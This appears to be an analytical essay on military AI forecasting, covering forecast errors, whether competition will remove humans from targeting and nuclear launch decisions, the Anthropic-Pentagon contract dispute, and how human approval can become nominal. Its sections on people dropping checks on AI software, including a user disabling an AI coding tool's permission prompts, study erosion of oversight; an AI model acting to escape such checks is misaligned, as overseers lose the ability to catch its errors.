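Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in October and found that most had been too cautious. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

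Some of the errors were very large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September.

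*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely fast AI progress, turned out to be one of the more accurate forecasts. Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace. At that rate, a development it predicted two years ahead would arrive three to ten months late, whereas the automated battlefield Westmoreland predicted was decades late.

Epoch AI, a research group, found smaller errors when it checked a survey of forecasts for 2025. The median forecaster expected AI to score 40 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and the result was 40.7. Forecasts for three other tests were at least fairly close, but the median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. People have therefore forecast some things accurately, though some of the largest errors are very recent.

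Todd also found that most forecasters, himself included, had correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, though many of them had underestimated what it could do. Military forecasters could likewise underestimate AI's abilities and still be right that it will change the military slowly.

### Four forecasts in one

The claim that "AI will transform war by 2036" combines at least four forecasts: what the machines will be able to do, whether armed forces will use them widely, whether using them will change the outcome of campaigns, and whether people will stop making the decisions. The table applies these questions to two of the cases above.

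| Question | Robotic scout vehicles | AI targeting in the Iran war |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: can a machine do the task? | Yes, by 2018 | Yes for many targets, though its accuracy is not public |
| Fielding: do American forces use it widely? | Not by 2025 | Yes |
| Military effect: did it change the campaign? | No campaign has tested it | It helped speed up strikes, but Iran kept fighting |
| Human removal: did people stop deciding? | No, soldiers control the vehicle | No, according to officials |

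Todd mostly measured capability, while the military record mostly consists of systems that were not fielded successfully or did not have the intended effect, so both can be accurate. Someone who gives AI a 90 per cent chance of being capable enough, a 50 per cent chance of wide use if it is, and a 40 per cent chance of changing campaigns once in use should put the chance of all three at only 18 per cent (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4).

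An army can hand control to a machine before the other steps have succeeded. Patriot crews used automatic mode in 2003 even though tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft. An army can also keep people in charge of a machine that works very well.

The delay between capability and use may shrink as AI improves. AI can already write much of the software that connects military systems, and it may help engineers design and manufacture drones faster. If so, rapid progress in capability would eventually lead to earlier fielding too. It would do less to resolve problems with budgets, classification and agreements between allies, which held back the Pentagon's joint network.

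### Working out the odds

Bayes' rule is a way of calculating how far new evidence should change a belief. The numbers in this example are invented to show the method.

One forecast is that by 2036 AI will find most of the moving targets American forces strike, with people still approving the strikes. Suppose forecasts of this kind are either fairly reliable, with 60 per cent coming true on time, or unreliable, with only 10 per cent doing so. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely should give this forecast a 35 per cent chance, the average of 60 and 10.

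If such forecasts were reliable, the chance of the four clear misses in a row would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 2.6 per cent. If they were unreliable, it would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. The misses are about 26 times as likely if the forecasts are unreliable, so the chance that they are reliable falls from 50 per cent to about 4 per cent. The chance that the forecast comes true then falls from 35 per cent to 12 per cent.

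That is too harsh, because the four misses are not independent evidence. Two of them come from the same section of one law, and people remember all four partly because they were misses. If we make the crude correction of counting them as a single miss, the chance that the forecasts are reliable falls to 31 per cent (0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9)), and the forecast falls to 25 per cent.

The Iran war is evidence in the other direction. Suppose AI-assisted targeting on that scale was twice as likely if forecasts about military AI have become reliable as if they have not. The chance that they are reliable then rises to 47 per cent, and the forecast rises back to 34 per cent, almost where it started. A larger factor would be hard to justify, because the military had prepared targets before the war and has not published how accurate the software was.

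The war should have much less effect on a forecast that software will choose most targets without anyone approving each one. Officials maintain that people chose the targets in Iran, so the evidence might be, say, only 1.25 times as likely if such forecasts are reliable than if they are not.

| | AI finds most moving targets by 2036 | AI chooses most targets without approval by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
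| Starting estimate | 35% | 35% |
| After past misses, counted as one | 25% | 25% |
| After the Iran war | 34% | 28% |

Most people would start the second forecast lower than the first, but the table starts both at the same figure, only to make the effect of the evidence easier to compare.

The result depends heavily on how many independent failures the record contains. Counting all four misses separately puts the first forecast at 14 per cent instead of 34, even after the Iran war. People who disagree about military AI could usefully argue about how many of the failures are independent, since that affects the result more than the war does.

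### Signs that the pattern is ending

More targets struck, more user accounts and bigger budgets would not show that the pattern has ended, because earlier programmes also had impressive totals. Some other observations would be much better evidence:

- Outside testers publish how many real targets the software misses and how many false ones it reports, in trials where the opposing side may hide, jam and use decoys. The results stay good after the opposing side has had months to learn.
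- The Pentagon meets a public deadline like Replicator's with machines that units have received, not with contracts.
- Investigators who inspect the ground after a campaign find that the damage matches what the software reported, and that the enemy lost the ability to do whatever the campaign was meant to stop.
- The number of people per machine falls, including technicians and analysts. One person reliably handling ten drones under jamming would be a very large change from Ukraine, where one small piloted drone has needed several people.
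- The military records how often people reject the software's recommendations, and later checks show that the software was usually right when they disagreed. Commanders would then have a good reason to stop approving each target. If people rarely reject anything because they have no time to look, a low rejection rate is only evidence of nominal human control.

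## Does military competition make the removal of humans inevitable?

Several writers expect commanders to stop approving each target because an enemy who doesn't wait for human approval will act first, rather than because software has proved more accurate than commanders. If these writers are right, people could lose control of military decisions while the software is still making serious mistakes.

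The argument has four premises:

1. Machines make decisions faster than people.
2. Waiting for a person to approve each action costs time that matters in battle.
3. At least one rival will stop waiting.
4. Forces that keep waiting will lose, or will copy the rival to avoid losing.

If all four are true, people will leave the loop even if every government would prefer to keep them in it.

Amir Husain, who runs an AI company, and John Allen, a retired Marine general, popularized the idea of hyperwar in a 2017 article called "On Hyperwar". The article defines hyperwar as conflict in which "human decision-making is almost entirely absent" from the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. People would give broad instructions, and machines would make thousands of decisions without further human approval. Software is cheap to copy and can run without breaks, so an army could have an almost unlimited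 supply of decision-makers.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) treats the same outcome as a danger that states might still avoid. He describes a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond and everyone may end up worse off. He quotes Robert Work, who founded Project Maven, asking how the United States should respond if competitors adopt "Terminators" that decide faster than people, "even if they're bad". In December 2025 Scharre told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that war might take several decades to outpace people.

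Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes how humans could lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. In his account, companies and armed forces will use many different AI systems, some with tighter restrictions than others, and will copy the ones that succeed. People will check the software's work carefully at first, but after months or years with nothing to correct, they will drop the checks to save effort. Countries that resist, he writes, "will simply be outcompeted". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, makes the same case more briefly.

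### Where seconds matter

Machines are faster than people at many military tasks, and Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in a day. But deciding faster helps much only if the decision took up a large part of the total time. If a cruise missile takes an hour to reach its target, cutting the approval time from two minutes to one second shortens the attack by about 3 per cent. A ship with 17 seconds to stop an incoming missile, however, cannot wait two minutes for approval.

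The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* limits the argument to decisions in which attack and defence happen very quickly. It accepts that people add value in planning, intelligence analysis and logistics. This narrower claim is much easier to defend than a forecast that machines will make nearly every decision in war.

Drone swarms could make that class larger. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre expects that large swarms will overwhelm human defenders and that the defenders will respond with more automation. If 200 drones arrived over five minutes and an operator needed ten seconds to judge each one, the operator could approve shots at only 30.

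Even when a fight is too fast for people to approve every shot, they can still decide when and where machines may shoot. The crew of a Phalanx gun, for example, can authorize automatic fire in advance and cancel it when the danger has passed.

### Would a rival stop waiting?

Russia is the most obvious candidate to remove human control. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a Russian diplomat acknowledged at a United Nations debate in May 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control, but said that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Just Security reports that Russia began using the V2U attack drone in February 2025. According to Ukrainian intelligence, the drone can choose and attack targets without an operator.

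China's position is less clear. Some of its military writers predict a battlefield too fast for people, but its army also sees the problems with AI targeting. In an October 2026 article on the American military's use of Maven, *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, China Military Online (中国军网) wrote that the system became noticeably less accurate against jamming, camouflage and urban cover, and that its output could overload commanders and make their decisions worse. Chinese officers have a motive to criticize an American system, but anyone who understands these weaknesses has reason to worry about similar Chinese software.

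Fear that a rival might remove humans from decisions to attack can be enough to make a government do so itself. Outsiders can't see whether a person approved an attack, and a software update could change overnight whether anyone has to. The Congressional Research Service notes the argument that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. If governments all reason this way, each could give up human control in response to something the others have not done.

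Scharre gives an example from the First World War. Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Both sides ended up using gas, which made soldiers suffer more without giving either side much of an advantage.

### Does the slower side lose?

Work's question is based on the assumption that fast, bad decisions could beat slower, better ones. Sometimes they could, since a correct decision to shoot at a missile is useless after the missile has hit. In other kinds of fighting, greater accuracy can make up for being much slower. Suppose one army attacks 100 targets an hour and half of them are real, while its enemy attacks 60 and 95 per cent are real. The slower army attacks 57 real targets an hour and the faster one attacks 50. The faster army also wastes 50 attacks an hour on false targets, while the slower one wastes three.

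Hendrycks's version holds only if less restrained forces win often enough for others to copy them. But the major powers have not fought one another directly for decades, so they have had few chances to learn in battle whether such forces do win. In peacetime, armed forces copy whatever looks impressive in exercises, sales presentations and other countries' wars. They may well remove people because they believe it works, but they could be wrong for years.

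Financial markets are the closest civilian comparison. Trading firms competed for speed until computers were buying and selling in milliseconds, and Scharre points out that this contributed to "flash crashes", or sudden lurches in prices. Regulators responded with automatic halts that stop trading for everyone when prices move too fast. Competition did push people out of individual trading decisions, but regulators had the authority to impose a pause on every firm, whereas states would have to agree on one themselves.

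### Why people stayed

Every programme from SAGE to Maven was funded because of competition with an enemy, yet people kept making the decisions about force. This was largely because the systems depended on them for tasks such as tracking bombers through chaff and weeding out Maven's false detections.

This is only limited reassurance, because the need for people shrinks as machines improve. If software makes a mistake in 10 per cent of cases and a human reviewer catches half of those mistakes, removing the reviewer lets through five more mistakes in every 100 cases. If better software makes a mistake in 0.1 per cent of cases, removing the same reviewer lets through only one more in every 2,000. The practical case for the reviewer is then a hundred times weaker, even if views about whether people ought to make such decisions have not changed.

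Armed forces have already stopped requiring human approval for each shot where machines were good enough. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that since the early 1980s about 40 of them have used weapons that can fire without this approval, mainly to defend against missiles. The practice remained mostly limited to missile defence for four decades, which counts against the idea that one exception quickly leads to others. But for most of that time, no software could have done the other jobs.

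Commanders may also remove people too early, because a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Software that makes a serious mistake once in every 100 cases has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 cases without one (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A few hundred correct recommendations would persuade many commanders that checking was a waste of time, but they would need thousands more to justify stopping the checks if each mistake could destroy a school.

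### What states want besides speed

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, makes the best case that competition will not simply remove humans. He argues that an unsafe or unreliable weapon is by definition one that doesn't work well, and that soldiers have a strong reason to reject bad weapons because their lives depend on the ones they use.

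Leaders also want to stay in control. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that they don't want to limit their own options in a crisis, when they may need to threaten, wait or back down. A machine that escalates faster than leaders can decide what to do takes those options away. The problem is worse when a rival also moves fast, so competition can give leaders a reason to keep people involved as well as a reason to remove them.

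The record supports him only in part. Armed forces care about reliability, but they often accept weapons before knowing how reliable those weapons are. Scharre cites the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors. Its developers were behind schedule and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The Army's use of Patriot's automatic mode in 2003 is another example.

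Horowitz explains how such mistakes happen. Early in a technology's life, people often overestimate it. Accidents can then make them trust it too little, even as it improves, and only experience teaches them how well it performs. The early overconfidence is the most dangerous because armed forces will remove people when they believe a machine is reliable, whether or not it is.

Dictatorships could either resist replacing humans with machines or favor it. A dictator who wants to make every important decision will dislike machines that act alone, but one who fears a coup may prefer machines to soldiers because machines will obey.

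### When removing the human pays

In a 2019 talk, GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, Horowitz set the gain in speed from autonomous weapons against the loss of human control. A simple inequality expresses that trade. Removing the human pays only if

gain from speed > added error rate × cost of an error

The added error rate is the number of extra mistakes that happen because nobody is checking. The numbers in these examples are invented.

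A hypothetical ship expects one missile attack today. It has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the missile if the crew must approve each shot, and a 90 per cent chance if it fires automatically. With 40 lives at stake, automatic fire saves 16 on average (0.4 × 40). It also adds a one-in-1,000 risk each day of shooting down an airliner carrying 300 people, an expected loss of 0.3 lives, so the ship should fire automatically. On a quiet patrol with a one-in-10,000 chance of attack each day, automatic fire saves only 0.0016 lives a day on average and the expected loss is still 0.3, so the crew should switch it off.

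Another example is a drone attacking a tank worth 100 points. Under jamming, a pilot has a 20 per cent chance of hitting the tank. Software raises that to 60 per cent, an expected gain of 40 points. Killing civilians counts as a loss of 500 points, and the software adds a 2 per cent chance of killing them in open country and a 15 per cent chance in a town.

For nuclear weapons, the benefit and risk of automatic launch can both be measured in nuclear wars. A country with well-hidden missile submarines can retaliate even after a surprise attack, so automatic launch might reduce its yearly chance of being attacked by only one in 100,000. A country that fears losing all its weapons in a first strike might estimate that reduction at one in 100. In both countries, automatic launch adds a one-in-1,000 chance each year of starting a war by mistake.

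| Invented case | Gain from speed | Added error rate × cost | Does removing the human pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship expecting a missile | 16 lives | 0.3 lives | Yes |
| Same ship on quiet patrol | 0.0016 lives | 0.3 lives | No |
| Drone in open country | 40 points | 10 points | Yes |
| Same drone in a town | 40 points | 75 points | No |
| Nuclear launch, secure country | 0.00001 wars a year | 0.001 wars a year | No |
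| Nuclear launch, insecure country | 0.01 wars a year | 0.001 wars a year | Yes, by its own estimate |

Competition mainly affects the left side of the inequality, the gain from speed. That gain may rise if a rival automates, but the machine makes as many mistakes as before and they do as much harm. In the town, the gain would have to almost double before removing the pilot was worthwhile. Better software lowers the right side, and removing the pilot in the town would be worthwhile once the added error rate fell below 8 per cent (40 ÷ 500). If the software made fewer mistakes than the pilot, removing the pilot would be worthwhile even with no gain in speed.

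How heavily an error weighs also depends on the army's values. An army that gave civilian deaths a tenth of the weight would put the harm in the town at 7.5 points instead of 75, and would let the drone attack alone. This is probably the most serious weakness in Horowitz's argument, because armed forces have strong reasons to avoid mistakes that kill their own troops but much weaker ones to avoid mistakes that kill strangers.

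### Jamming in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, competition is pushing people out of one step of the kill chain, though mostly because of jamming rather than the speed of decisions. A pilot steers a small attack drone using live video sent by radio. Russian jammers constantly cut the radio link, often just before the drone reaches its target. Some Ukrainian drones therefore carry software that takes over for about the last kilometre, using the drone's camera and sometimes a stored list of permitted targets. Husain and Allen had identified jamming as a weakness of remotely piloted aircraft.

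Countermeasures such as chaff and camouflage kept people in the earlier systems because the software could not handle them without human help. Jamming, by contrast, encourages militaries to remove people from the control of drones, because it cuts the drones off from their operators.

If a drone guides itself over the last kilometre to a target the pilot has already chosen, the pilot gives up less control than it may seem. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the targets on their screens, and the drones could continue after losing the signal. The Pentagon would call that semi-autonomous. But a drone that can recognize a chosen aircraft can probably recognize other aircraft too, so letting it choose its own targets may take little more than a change of software and orders.

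The evidence that armies have let weapons choose their own targets is weak. A 2021 UN report described Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data connection, and some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets, which the manufacturer disputes.

Both sides could also counter jamming without autonomy by using fibre-optic cables, which trail behind a drone for kilometres and carry the video without radio. A cable can break and limits how far the drone can fly, so it won't suit every mission. But it lets armies keep the pilot in control even under heavy jamming.

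### Nuclear launch

The Cold War put more pressure on human decisions than any other competition, since leaders might have had only minutes to respond to an attack. The Soviet Union therefore developed Perimeter to ensure retaliation even if a first strike killed the leadership. In most accounts, Perimeter would detect a nuclear attack and try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to launch. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

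If those accounts are right, the Soviet Union automated the transfer of authority but left people to carry out the launch. It accepted the added risk because it feared losing the ability to retaliate, like the insecure country in the table. Horowitz expects the same fear to matter most in the future. The more confident a government is that it could strike back, the less it gains from automation. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, could be more tempted to automate than the United States.

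In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. An automatic launch system connected to the same sensors might have started a war. But human judgment is a fragile protection, because a more trusting officer could have passed the alarm to his superiors.

Although their countries are military rivals, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither country had much to gain from automatic launch and both would suffer from a mistake. It didn't provide for inspections or stop either country from using AI in the warning systems that would inform the decision. A bill that a US Senate committee approved in June 2026 would ban AI from deciding to launch or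 detonate a nuclear weapon but would still allow it to help choose nuclear targets, according to the Arms Control Association.

### American policy and the Anthropic dispute

American policy on conventional weapons is less settled. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which American diplomats described in 2016 as deliberately flexible. Horowitz points out that the directive mainly governs how the Pentagon develops and approves weapons. The duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians comes from the law of war and would remain without the directive, but that duty doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

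The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and for redesigning military work around what AI can already do. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the strategy apparently dropped the requirement for human judgement. This may overstate the strategy's effect, since the directive containing that requirement was still in force. In July, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed offensive weapons that choose their own targets, though some projects, such as autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually become such weapons.

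That January, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth also ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose Claude model ran on Maven, refused to drop contract terms that barred fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which required defense contractors to stop using Claude in Pentagon work. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. CSIS reports that Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results.

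The two sides may have been closer on weapons than the dispute suggested. Horowitz told Schneider that Anthropic accepted that autonomous weapons could make sense but thought language models were not reliable enough to run them. He agreed, and said that as far as he knew the Pentagon was not asking for such weapons. According to Pirate Wires, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended the need for autonomy by citing Golden Dome, a proposed missile defence. Missile defence is the easiest case for removing people, so it is a poor guide to whether they should be removed from decisions about drones over a town.

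The outcome resembles the selection Hendrycks describes. One supplier kept a restriction, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to provide their models on classified networks. A single company's refusal therefore could not keep AI out of a use the Pentagon wanted. But the Pentagon, rather than a battlefield enemy, made that selection. Congress could write the same restriction into law for every supplier, so no company would lose business by accepting it.

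So far, official policy has favoured more autonomy. On 5 June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave early September as the deadline. In mid-September Oliverio still described the 2023 text as the policy in force. The Senate draft would put the requirement for human judgement into law, but it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

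Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). About two months later, the Pentagon set near-term deadlines for organizing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command could still keep people in every loop, but it will give autonomous weapons a permanent group of supporters inside the Pentagon.

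### Control on paper

People can also lose control without anyone removing them. This was the main concern at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, on 16 September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that AI had cut the time taken for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person making the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the software.

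Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that after a fast AI-assisted strike it can be hard to tell whether anyone exercised judgement. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate focused too much on how autonomous a system is. He wanted to know how the system fails in a particular setting and whether investigators can reconstruct its decisions. These questions apply both to a drone that fires by itself and to software that only recommends a target.

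More time for each decision would help, but it might not be enough. Horowitz cites experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people monitored a task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to point out, and they followed its bad advice even when their training and perfectly accurate instruments contradicted it.

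Nominal human control can also produce misleading evidence for removing people altogether. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who has five minutes for each target catches 40 of the mistakes, but one who has ten seconds catches only five and approves the other 45. Anyone who sees only the records of the ten-second reviews will find five rejections in 1,000 and may conclude that the software is 99.5 per cent accurate and the reviewer is barely needed.

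Something similar happens in ordinary life. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Horowitz, described using Claude Code, an AI programming tool that asks for permission before it acts. After a few weeks of approving its requests, he found a setting that stopped it asking. Nothing had gone wrong, and the tool was much faster that way. A bad line of code is usually easy to fix, so that was probably a reasonable choice, but an officer approving air strikes could form the same habit.

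ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that human supervision breaks down in realistic conditions, and that keeping people involved becomes harder as armed forces buy more autonomous systems. The first claim is too general, since crews have sometimes stopped automated systems in time. The second is more convincing, because an army that has dismissed its analysts and planned its operations around instant approval can't restore human judgement by changing a setting.

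Horowitz worries less about rogue drones than about senior leaders who trust software recommendations too much. Soldiers who operate weapons have procedures and training to guard against overtrust, but a general or a president using Maven may have neither. Such a leader would be in the loop and could reject any recommendation, yet might choose only among the options the software had ranked.

The Pentagon could measure how much control its reviewers have by slipping known false targets into their work during exercises run at the pace of a real war. Airports already test security staff this way, by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. Reviewers have real control if they catch most of the false targets, but if they approve nearly all of them, they need more time, better information or fewer targets.
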